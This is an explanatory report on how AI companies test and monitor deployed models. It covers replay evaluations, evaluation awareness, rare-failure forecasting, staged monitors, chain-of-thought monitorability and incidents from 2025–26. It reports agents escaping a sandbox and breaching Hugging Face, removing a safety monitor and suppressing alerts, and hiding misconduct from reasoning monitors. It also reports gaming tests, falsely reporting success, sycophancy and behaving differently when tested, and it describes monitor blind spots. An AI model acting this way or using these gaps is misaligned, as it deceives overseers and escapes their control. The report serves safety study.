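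To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. Because the conversations now matched, any difference from the actual rate had to come from the artificial environment in which the model ran. They found that the environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfectly realistic environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main problem was that they ran the model with different software from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed it. Another round of blind forecasts would show whether the fix is enough.

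The study's other result on calculator hacking suggests that the method can discover new kinds of failure. When the researchers simulated the release of GPT-5.1 and ran their automated audit on the answers, the audit identified calculator hacking. They conclude that the audit would have revealed the behaviour before release.

This is a retrospective claim about a behaviour the researchers already knew about. Williams and colleagues call it limited evidence because it rests on a single, fairly common behaviour. OpenAI goes further in one passage of its announcement, stating that the method "was able to surface calculator hacking before release", but the study supports only the weaker claim that it could have done so.

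An audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations after release found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues calculated that it should have found any that occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 answers. The 3/*n* rule would give a lower threshold for 700,000 conversations, about 0.4 in 100,000. But an auditor may not recognise one strange answer as a new type, so the researchers assumed that an auditor would need ten examples of a new type to be sure of noticing it. They also assumed that there were no more than ten new types to find.

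A behaviour just below that threshold could still affect many people. In July 2025, people sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages each week. If the behaviour occurred in 2.9 of every 100,000 answers to those messages, there would be more than 500,000 cases a week.

### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

Realistic tests also reduce the risk that a model will recognise it is being tested and behave differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Schoen, of the research organisation Apollo Research, and Nitishinskaya, of OpenAI, report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that evaluation awareness has already affected the results of tests for misaligned behaviour.

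An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.3% of the cases it classifies as tests and 3% of all others. If it correctly classifies 99% of tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of about 0.33%. If it wrongly classifies 5% of real conversations as tests, it will misbehave in about 2.9% of real conversations, nearly nine times the measured rate, and running more of the same tests would not reveal the difference.

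In one measure of evaluation awareness, Williams and colleagues gave complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy classified as tests between 98.9% and 100% of the conversations from each group of traditional tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It usually relied on obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations it misclassified came from people trying out the model's abilities or wanting help with schoolwork.

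This shows that GPT-5.2 can tell tests from real conversations when asked, but not that it thinks about whether it is being tested during a test, so the researchers also read the reasoning it wrote before answering. In tests for misaligned behaviour, the model stated that it was undergoing such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The broader category of any reasoning about how someone might check or score its work appeared in 62% to 76% of cases in these tests and 0.12% in real use.

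On all these measures, the replayed conversations were close to real ones. For example, the copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests. This is probably the method's best-supported advantage, since the differences from traditional tests are so large. But two of the three measures depend on the model's written reasoning, as does the grading of several kinds of misbehaviour. A future model might reason less openly or learn to hide its intentions, which would make these measurements too low.

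Evaluation awareness also makes it harder to judge whether safety training works. OpenAI trained its o3 and o4-mini models to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming (secretly pursuing aims of their own) before they acted. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI cautions that the models' growing ability to recognise tests may have affected these results. Some of the drop may therefore have occurred only because the models suspected they were being tested.

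### Estimating failures too rare to observe

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. Replaying a conversation produces one answer, which shows only whether the model failed that time. Researchers can learn more from each question by measuring how close the model came to failing.

This is common even in models with safety training. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models without trying to get around their safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five by this measure, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

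In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such probabilities to predict failures in a much larger set of questions than they had tested. They measured the probability that each test question would produce the bad behaviour, then used the ten highest probabilities to estimate how much higher the maximum would be in the larger set.

Their method relies on a regularity in these extreme values. If *Q* is the probability that only one question in *n* exceeds, then −log *Q* tends to fall as a power of *n*. In an invented example, it halves with each tenfold increase in the number of questions:

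| One question in | −ln *Q* | Probability of failure exceeded by that question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

Someone who tested 1,000 questions would measure the first two rows and might see no harmful answers. By extending the pattern, they could predict that 100,000 questions would probably include one that makes the model fail about a third of the time.

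Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and about a third were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a test that found no failures would have given only the 3/*n* limit.

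Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because the researchers could calculate that quickly. But a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers collected repeated answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of information. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether at least one request would succeed more than half the time.

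Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate the probability that a model gives any harmful answer from fewer answers. They alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, then collect its answers. They give an answer less weight the less likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one, a method called importance sampling. Suppose 50 of the altered model's 500 answers are harmful, and the altered model was 1,000 times as likely as the original to write each of those 50. Each counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimated rate for the original model is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would probably include no harmful ones.

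The estimates matched those that ordinary sampling produced with 10 to 20 times as many samples. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude when Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised the probability that Phi-4 would comply from about 1 in a million to 19%. A developer who had tested only the original wording would have thought the model almost perfectly safe on that subject.

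Importance sampling requires access to the model's parameters, which outside testers rarely have for leading commercial models. Angell and colleagues applied it to small models, single questions and fixed sets of requests. They also relied on a language model to recognise harmful answers. Their method could in principle cover longer conversations, but a tester would need to simulate how users reply.

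Forecasts from small samples can be badly wrong even when the measurements are accurate. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method of Jones and colleagues to real WildChat prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

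A test before release can miss a dangerous behaviour simply because it has too few prompts. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none like it, while 10 billion real prompts will contain about 100. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from test results to real use, assuming that test and real prompts come from the same mixture and that the test set is large enough to show how the model responds to the most dangerous ones. If a model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no method of extrapolation will predict the rare failures.

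Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its rare failures are easier to forecast. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings: a game in which a model must not reveal a password, and a grid with hidden traps. On the toxic prompts, the typical improvement was about threefold. The training compares forecasts from a small set of inputs with results from a larger one, so the larger set still has to contain some of the rare inputs.

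There is also no settled way to score such forecasts. Estimating zero for something that does happen is a serious error, but some common scoring rules give it an infinite penalty, which makes comparisons impossible. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a rule that keeps the penalty finite and lets the user penalise underestimates more than overestimates. Penalising underestimates more makes sense for safety, because an estimate that is too low gives false reassurance.

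### Very rare events, new tools and changed uses

OpenAI says it cannot expect its simulation to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. Yet at 18 billion messages a week, a failure in one of every 10 million messages would occur about 1,800 times. That rate would be trivial for rude replies but not for detailed help with a biological weapon.

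Extrapolation can cover more queries than a test can, but Jones and colleagues have checked it only up to about 1,000 times as many queries as the test used. They expect the same pattern to hold for billions of queries but could not verify this, because doing so would require running billions of queries.

Tools pose a different problem for testers. An AI agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network hundreds of times in one task, and each result affects what it does next. If testers connect an unreleased agent to real systems, it could leak data or damage files. If they don't, they have to build convincing imitations of those systems.

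Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. They worked from about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using a coding agent, and gave the imitating model the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a collection of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. They then showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one. With basic imitation, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all the additional information, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

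The result is encouraging for tools that people already use, though a language model may overlook differences that would affect an agent's behaviour. But a new tool has no past responses to copy. For example, when a company first gives a chatbot access to users' bank accounts, no earlier conversations show what people will ask it to do with them or what will go wrong. Staff may find some of the problems by trying the tool inside the company.

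People also change how they use a model when it improves. Someone who got useless legal advice from an old model may have stopped asking, but may rely on the new one to draft a contract. Replayed conversations contain few such requests. World events, school terms and new products also change the mix of requests. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes to the models' instructions during the same period may explain some of this variation. They suggest using the most recent conversations.

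The four models in the study were closely related and were released within about seven months of each other. Their users probably asked for similar things from one release to the next, which made the forecasts easier. The study is therefore weak evidence about how the method would perform after a large jump in ability, when a developer would have the most reason to use it.

### What targeted tests do better

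OpenAI presents its simulation as an addition to traditional tests and recommends targeted tests for rare but severe risks. A tester who already knows what to look for does not have to wait for it to turn up in ordinary conversations.

Writing test requests can be far more efficient than sampling conversations at random. Suppose one conversation in a million contains a serious request for help with a biological weapon. A random sample of 1.3 million conversations would include about one. A tester can instead write 1,000 such requests, and if the model refuses them all, the 3/*n* rule limits its failure rate on similar requests to about 3 in 1,000. Among 1.2 billion conversations there would be about 1,200 such requests, so the expected number of failures would be at most about 4. To get the same assurance from random sampling, the tester would need about a billion conversations without a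 failure.

This calculation assumes that real requests are like the tester's and that their number stays the same. Attackers violate both assumptions, because they rephrase a request when the model refuses and come back more often when it complies. In response, testers can rewrite each request many times and measure probabilities instead of single answers, as Angell and colleagues did. They can also have specialists attack the model over several days.

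Targeted tests can also measure capability, which replayed conversations mostly do not. Few ordinary users ask a chatbot to break into a computer network, so their conversations reveal little about whether it could. A tester can set up an artificial network, give the model tools and repeated attempts, and see how far it gets. Sandbagging can still make the result too low, but if the model succeeds, the tester knows it has the ability, whatever its motives or usual behaviour.

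Targeted tests are therefore the better use of a limited budget for severe risks that are already listed. They do not help with unlisted risks, because a tester has to know what the 1,000 requests should be about before writing them. Before GPT-5.1, for example, nobody had a reason to check whether a model that appeared to be searching the web was actually doing arithmetic.

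## How monitoring works and what it cannot see

People who monitor a model in use may notice a failure that no tester thought to look for. But developers mostly use monitoring to look for harms they already fear.

### What counts as monitoring

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4). The survey defines monitoring as any measurement made after a system has gone into at least partial operation. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies.

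They sort monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question. The examples in the table are invented and concern a clinic chatbot that reminds patients of appointments.

| Category | Guiding question | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of reminders that give the right date |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Minutes a month in which the chatbot does not answer |
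| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and of high quality? | Whether patients realise they are writing to a machine |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to extract another patient's details |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Whether the clinic keeps health data longer than the law allows |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some patients stop contacting the clinic altogether |

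Some monitoring is ordinary software maintenance. Engineers were building automated quality checks into their development process by 2008, and a clinic can buy tools that count failed requests. Nobody has a comparable tool for measuring human flourishing. Rao and colleagues at NIST list choosing how to measure benefits to people among the unsolved problems, along with detecting drift and recognising deceptive behaviour.

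Their definition of monitoring is broad enough to include evaluation, but the two produce different evidence. In an evaluation, a tester chooses the model's inputs. In monitoring, the company observes whatever users send, including requests no tester imagined. In an audit, someone, preferably an outsider, checks at a particular time whether a company's controls exist and work, and may use monitoring records as evidence. Incident reporting begins when somebody notices a harm and tells others about it. That person may be an engineer reading an alert, a customer or a journalist.

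Monitoring can show models behaving better in real use than they did in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how someone might be testing them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised the researchers, since one would expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being tested. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in use, so the test was a fair guide to which model was safer, but it did not reliably predict how often each would ignore a warning.

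### Four steps that can each fail

Monitoring prevents harm only if the company records the event, a person or program recognises it as harmful, the alert reaches someone able to act, and that person or an automatic control stops the event in time. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, proposes that companies should at least log all their own use of their models, analyse the logs and follow up on worrying patterns, which roughly matches the first three steps. It also proposes a stronger version that can intervene while the model is working.

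The chances of success multiply. Suppose a company records 95% of harmful events, its monitor recognises 80% of those, 90% of the resulting alerts reach someone, and that person stops 70% of the events in time:

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.70 ≈ 0.48

The company stops fewer than half of the harmful events. If it buys a better monitor that recognises 99% of recorded events, it still stops only 59% of the harmful ones.

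OpenAI has published more than most companies about its internal monitoring, and it has had gaps in all four steps. In July 2026, several of its agents escaped from an isolated environment during an internal test of hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account of a post the company published in October, OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misbehaviour during those tests, so they could not have detected the escape.

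Agents can also interfere with monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* describes two cases from October 2026. One agent removed a safety monitor while copying code. The other suppressed security alerts because it thought an earlier instruction not to send Slack messages also applied to them. OpenAI did not class either case among its most severe, and said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

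Speed is the usual difficulty at the last step. In August 2026 OpenAI said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. That may be soon enough to interrupt an agent that spends a day working its way into a network. But an agent can delete a database in seconds, so a company has to prevent such actions by limiting the agent's permissions.

### A staged search for listed harms

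OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 29 October, describes the new system, which searches for kinds of misconduct that the company has named in advance. In August, OpenAI listed unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. The October paper also covers deception and the manipulation of evaluations.

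OpenAI applies a lightweight check widely and more intensive checks to whatever looks suspicious, because checking every action thoroughly would take too many resources. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI both describe four layers.

| Layer | What does the checking | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes, small programs that flag worrying patterns in the model's internal activity | The internal activity at every token the model produces |
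| 1 | A language model acting as reviewer | The agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and use of tools |
| 2 | An AI agent acting as investigator | The agent's available history, the purpose of the task, and the results of code the investigator runs in isolation |
| 3 | An automated investigation, for sensitive work only | The transcript compared with network logs, other system records and past incidents |

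OpenAI sets the probes to catch as many cases as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms. At the second layer, a security investigator looks for cases that may need someone to intervene, and a separate alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger. High-priority security alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts pause the work automatically. When OpenAI replayed the July incident through the new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped.

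Reinforcement learning of the most advanced models, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for its results, goes directly to the reviewer without probes. So does internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer checks both at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. An agent may work for a long time before either happens, and OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes.

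The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI's system monitors all internal Codex traffic and every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The system covers most workloads for models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also built staged monitors, but theirs are meant to catch dangerous requests from users. The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* compares papers the two companies published on them. Anthropic's monitor screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and examines both the request and the answer. Google DeepMind's screens for help with cyberattacks and examines only the request. In Google DeepMind's study, known tricks for getting around safeguards succeeded more than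 1% of the time against every method tested.

Outsiders cannot tell from the October post how good OpenAI's system is because, as Diario TI notes, OpenAI gave no detection rates. The company reported only that monitors built on its model GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors built on two sister models, partly because engineers had tuned the instructions for Sol. Anyone estimating how many alarms such a system would produce has to assume some rates.

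### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose 1,000 of a billion interactions are harmful, and a monitor flags 99% of the harmful ones and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises 990 true alarms and about a million false ones, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is true.

In general, if a share *b* of interactions is harmful, the monitor flags a share *s* of the harmful ones, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones, then:

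share of alarms that are true = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When harm is very rare, *b* is tiny and false alarms make up nearly all of the denominator. Raising *s* from 99% to 100% would add 10 true alarms, alongside a million false ones.

A further check of the same quality helps much more, provided that its errors are independent of those of the previous check.

| Interactions still flagged | Harmful | Harmless | Share of alarms that are true |
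|---|---|---|---|
| After one check | 990 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| After two checks | 980 | 1,000 | 49% |
| After three checks | 970 | 1 | 99.9% |

If a person needs two minutes to judge an alarm, a million alarms take about 33,000 hours, or some 20 years of full-time work. The 1,980 alarms that remain after the second check take 66 hours. Because the second check examines only the million or so flagged interactions, it adds only about a tenth to the total cost even if it costs 100 times as much per interaction as the first. Each check misses 1% of the harmful cases that reach it, which is a small loss here but a serious one if a single missed case could be catastrophic.

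It is optimistic to assume that the two checks make independent errors. A crime novelist's conversation about poison may look dangerous to any program that reads the text. If one in ten of the million false alarms comes from conversations like this, and the second check always gets them wrong too, about 101,000 false alarms remain instead of 1,000, and fewer than 1% of alarms are true. A second check is therefore more useful when it draws on different evidence than when it reads the same transcript. OpenAI's third layer adds network logs, which can show whether an agent that discussed an attack actually contacted another computer.

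Frequent misbehaviour is much easier to monitor than rare misbehaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% of sessions contained severe cases of evading monitoring, and about 2% contained severe cases of misrepresenting success. Applied to one of these behaviours, the same hypothetical monitor would flag about 170 of the 172 bad sessions and 8 of the others, so 95% of its alarms would be true after a single check. Good results in a trial on common misbehaviour are therefore little evidence of how well the same monitor would detect a one-in-a-million event.

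False alarms already limit what OpenAI does with its alerts. Only alerts from the training of its most advanced models can wake staff at any hour, Diario TI reports. Alerts from other work go out during working hours, and OpenAI has switched off alerts to people for internal Codex traffic. It is developing a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. The pause would stop harmful activity even if nobody answered the alert, but unanswered false alarms would interrupt legitimate work.

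A monitor's misses are harder to count than its false alarms, because nobody examines what the monitor lets through. OpenAI deals with this by sending the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes let through. Such a sample will seldom catch an isolated miss, but it can reveal a large gap in the monitoring. In the example, the first check misses 10 harmful interactions, and a 5% sample has only a 40% chance of including any of them. But if the probes missed a new kind of harm that occurred 1,000 times, the sample would include about 50 cases.

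Reviewing a sample of interactions is also expensive. A 5% sample of a billion interactions is 50 million, about 50 times as many as the first check flagged, and a reviewer with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise another 50,000 false alarms. The reviewer may also miss a new kind of harm if its instructions describe only the old kinds.

### Looking for patterns that nobody listed

A company that wants to find unlisted harms has to start from what people and models are doing, and decide afterwards whether any of it is harmful. Anthropic's Clio, which produced the breakdown of a million conversations with Claude, is an early example of this approach:

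1. A language model writes a short summary of each conversation and leaves out details that could identify the user.
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers, and groups those that lie close together.
3. A language model gives each group a title and description. The system discards groups that contain too few users.
4. Analysts read the descriptions and sizes of the groups, and look more closely at any that seem odd.

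Anthropic's researchers used Clio to find a network of accounts sending similar prompts to produce spam meant to push websites up in search results. No single conversation broke the company's rules, so a monitor that checked each one separately would have missed the abuse, which was visible only in the pattern across accounts.

Discarding small groups of conversations protects privacy but also hides rare harms. A thousand harmful conversations among a billion may be spread over dozens of subjects and many countries, and many of the groups they form would be too small to keep. Clustering by subject also does little to reveal misbehaviour that occurs across many subjects. Calculator hacking, for example, might occur in conversations about football, shopping or train times, and clustering would group each of these with other conversations on the same subject.

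*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method OpenAI uses to look for the model's mistakes rather than the user's topics. A reasoning model reads users' responses, detects that something has gone wrong and tries to diagnose it. For instance, a user may complain that the assistant claims to have opened a file it never opened. The complaint identifies the fault, so nobody needs to have listed it beforehand.

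The method depends on users noticing the fault. In one session that Zhang describes, a coding agent had to update a set of software tests. It noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but in its closing message it reported, with a green tick, that it had converted the integration tests. A user who trusted that message had no reason to complain. A reviewer that read the agent's reasoning and was looking for exaggerated claims of success could have found the contradiction at once.

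Analysts may be unable to tell whether a new pattern of use is harmful, even when the pattern is easy to see. Suppose more and more people ask a chatbot to settle arguments with their partners. Analysts can measure the increase, but they cannot tell from a description of the conversations whether the advice helps couples or slowly damages their ability to talk to each other. To find out, they would have to follow the couples over time or ask a specialist.

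By the end of 2025, few AI companies had promised to search for any risks they had not already listed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because their frameworks did not define a process for detecting new threats.

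Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for identifying known and unknown risks was 16%. A company that matched the best of its peers on each criterion in that area would have scored 47%, so the low scores are partly due to companies not using methods that their peers already use.

These scores measure what companies have written down, and Stelling and colleagues point out that practice may differ. They also point out that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involves judgement. Their criterion for unknown risks centres on open-ended red teaming. A company that clustered millions of conversations every week, without promising to do so, could still have scored near zero. The results are evidence that outsiders could not hold companies to searching for unknown risks, but weaker evidence that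 no company did so.

### Traffic that the developer does not see

Monitoring is most limited when an open-weight model runs on someone else's computer, where neither the developer's probes nor clustering can help. An email provider may still notice a wave of fraudulent messages, and a bank may notice unusual transfers. But they usually cannot tell which model produced a message, or whether any model did, so the developer may never learn that its model was involved.

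Developers also don't monitor some of the traffic that passes through their own computers. OpenAI runs a version of its staged system on outside customers' requests, but only when they use tools with models above its critical threshold for cyber capabilities. For other companies' software, according to Diario TI, the system covers requests with tools made through one interface, the Responses API, but not those made through another, Chat Completions. OpenAI's monitoring also follows its agreements with some customers to retain none of their data, so the monitor may have less context for assessing a request.

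Outside customers get a different response, too. The external system can pause a conversation where the product supports this and give the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. It does not routinely pass flagged cases to OpenAI's reviewers. This makes sense when an agent has exceeded its instructions and the customer wants to know. It helps much less when the customer is attacking somebody, because the warning then goes to the attacker. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, names both misuse and misalignment as threats to guard against in external use, and a company needs a separate way to report each.

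Privacy is a good reason to leave some conversations unread. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and a company that kept and examined everything would create a privacy risk of its own. Clio reduces the conflict between monitoring and privacy by showing analysts groups of conversations rather than the text of each one, but investigating a suspicious group may still require someone to read the conversations in it.

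Monitoring a company's internal use does not make up for the missing traffic. OpenAI acknowledges that its internal usage reflects its researchers' workflows and that findings may not carry over to other settings. For example, researchers who use an agent to write software are unlikely to discover how it treats a lonely teenager. OpenAI adds that when a safeguard blocks an action, the company cannot learn what the model would have done next, and that rare failures may take long observation to detect.

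### Harm outside the transcript

Even a complete record of a conversation may not contain the harm, because it does not show the malicious link that a criminal later adds to an innocently worded email, or what a user does with advice. In the British medical experiment, participants often gave final answers that left out a relevant condition the model had mentioned. Someone monitoring only the conversations would have missed this and could easily have concluded that the system was working fairly well.

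A sequence of actions can also be harmful even when each action looks acceptable on its own. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes internal use of a model trained to work on a task for a long time. Staff observed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to the model, then wrote new tests and added monitoring of the agent's whole sequence of actions.

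In The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, Chetan Arora, a software specialist at Monash University, lists four kinds of behaviour that current monitoring systems are particularly likely to miss. They are slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic, coordination visible only across a group of agents, an agent's changes to its own activity logs, and the use of a permitted tool for a purpose nobody intended. One of his examples is an OpenAI agent that was collecting public data on medical spending from an Australian government website. When the site denied it access by one route, the agent tried another. Arora thinks the monitoring should have treated the second attempt as a warning sign.

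His rule is easy to program but would raise many false alarms, because competent agents also try another route when they hit a broken link. To tell acceptable workarounds from unacceptable ones, the monitor needs a specification of what the agent was allowed to do. Arora argues that many organisations have never written one, so their monitors compare an agent's actions with an unwritten idea of good behaviour.

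Slow effects on society leave even less trace in a transcript. NIST's sixth category covers human flourishing, but Rao and colleagues at NIST restrict their survey to the AI system and the components that interact directly with it, leaving out social indicators and broad economic trends. That limit is reasonable for a survey of system monitoring, but it means a company could monitor all six categories and still not learn whether its product was reducing job openings for junior staff.

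Labour statistics and long-term studies of users can reveal such effects, but they take years and do not clearly identify the cause. If hiring of junior programmers falls, AI may be responsible, but so may high interest rates. Researchers can compare occupations that use AI heavily with similar ones that do not, but this requires data on who uses AI, much of which belongs to developers.

### Reasoning that becomes harder to read

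Many current monitors depend on reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, describes this as a unique opportunity for safety. Written reasoning can reveal what a model intends when its actions may leave that unclear. For example, an agent may delete a log file to tidy up or to hide something it should not have done, and the deletion looks the same either way.

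*Monitoring Monitorability*, published by OpenAI, found in experiments that monitors which read a model's reasoning worked better in practical settings than monitors which saw only its actions. Most of the leading models it compared were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. The paper also proposes tests that developers can use to track monitorability over time. These tests could identify simple models that researchers had trained to obscure their reasoning.

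Both papers warn that readable reasoning may be fragile. One threat is training that lowers a model's reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct. The model can then raise its reward either by behaving better or by no longer writing the misconduct down. OpenAI has seen agents stop writing it down while they continued to exploit flaws in the reward. When a training example triggers a monitor for misalignment, OpenAI therefore keeps the example in training and leaves the reward unchanged.

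This policy protects the monitor, but if an agent earned its reward by cheating, training still strengthens the cheating until engineers find and fix the flaw in the task. The policy is worthwhile only if someone acts on what the monitor finds. Otherwise, the company keeps rewarding misconduct that it has clearly recorded.

Reasoning may also become less informative without any deliberate pressure on it. *Astra is hard to monitor* reproduces a September 2026 statement in which OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessors. If later models showed similar declines, the company expected soon to have "significantly reduced confidence" in its current systems' ability to detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour. It was investigating whether it could reverse the change and studying alternatives that examine a model's internal activity.

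OpenAI already has one such alternative in its activation probes, which, like network logs, do not need the model to write anything down. But a probe is a classifier, so someone has to decide which patterns it should flag. OpenAI is still assessing whether its probes detect unfamiliar forms of misalignment, which is why it sends the random 5% to a reviewer that reads the agent's reasoning. If that reasoning became uninformative, the company could probably still catch many of the harms on its list, but it would lose one of its few ways of noticing harms that are not on it.

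## How the failures of 2025 and 2026 were found

Seven failures that AI companies disclosed in 2025 and 2026 show how testing and monitoring have worked in practice. One way to compare them is by detection delay, the time between the start of a harmful event and its discovery by someone able to act. A short delay is useful only if that person acts. In two cases, staff had a warning beforehand but carried on.

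### A flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff spent the next two days watching early use and reading feedback, and by Sunday, about three days after the release began, they could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

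OpenAI already knew about this kind of failure, which researchers call sycophancy. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. But no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI's research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of that process either.

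The tests that OpenAI did run looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Their approval was a poor check for flattery, because people tend to like being flattered. Training had a similar weakness, since the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had looked beneficial individually may have combined to make the model sycophantic.

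Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good test results and went ahead, which it later called "the wrong call". It could have treated the testers' unease as a reason to look further. Such unease is hard to act on because it doesn't identify a fault, and a company that cancelled every release over it would release very little. But a tester could have shown the model a hundred bad business plans and counted how many it praised.

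OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over personality or reliability problems, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement, and planned an extra trial phase for volunteers.

### An espionage campaign that used Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work.

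AI help with cyberattacks was among the harms best known in advance. Weidinger and colleagues had listed it in 2021, and Anthropic's own tests had shown that its models' hacking skills doubled in six months. Those tests measured what the models could do, but they could not show who would use the models for an attack, when, or against whom.

Anthropic noticed the suspicious activity itself, in mid-September. It investigated for ten days, closed the accounts it identified, notified the organisations affected and later extended its detection tools. It did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took. Some of the break-ins succeeded before Anthropic stopped the campaign, and the public learned of it two months after Anthropic did.

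Anthropic could notice the campaign because the attackers were using its servers and not an open-weight model on their own computers.

### OpenAI's long-running model

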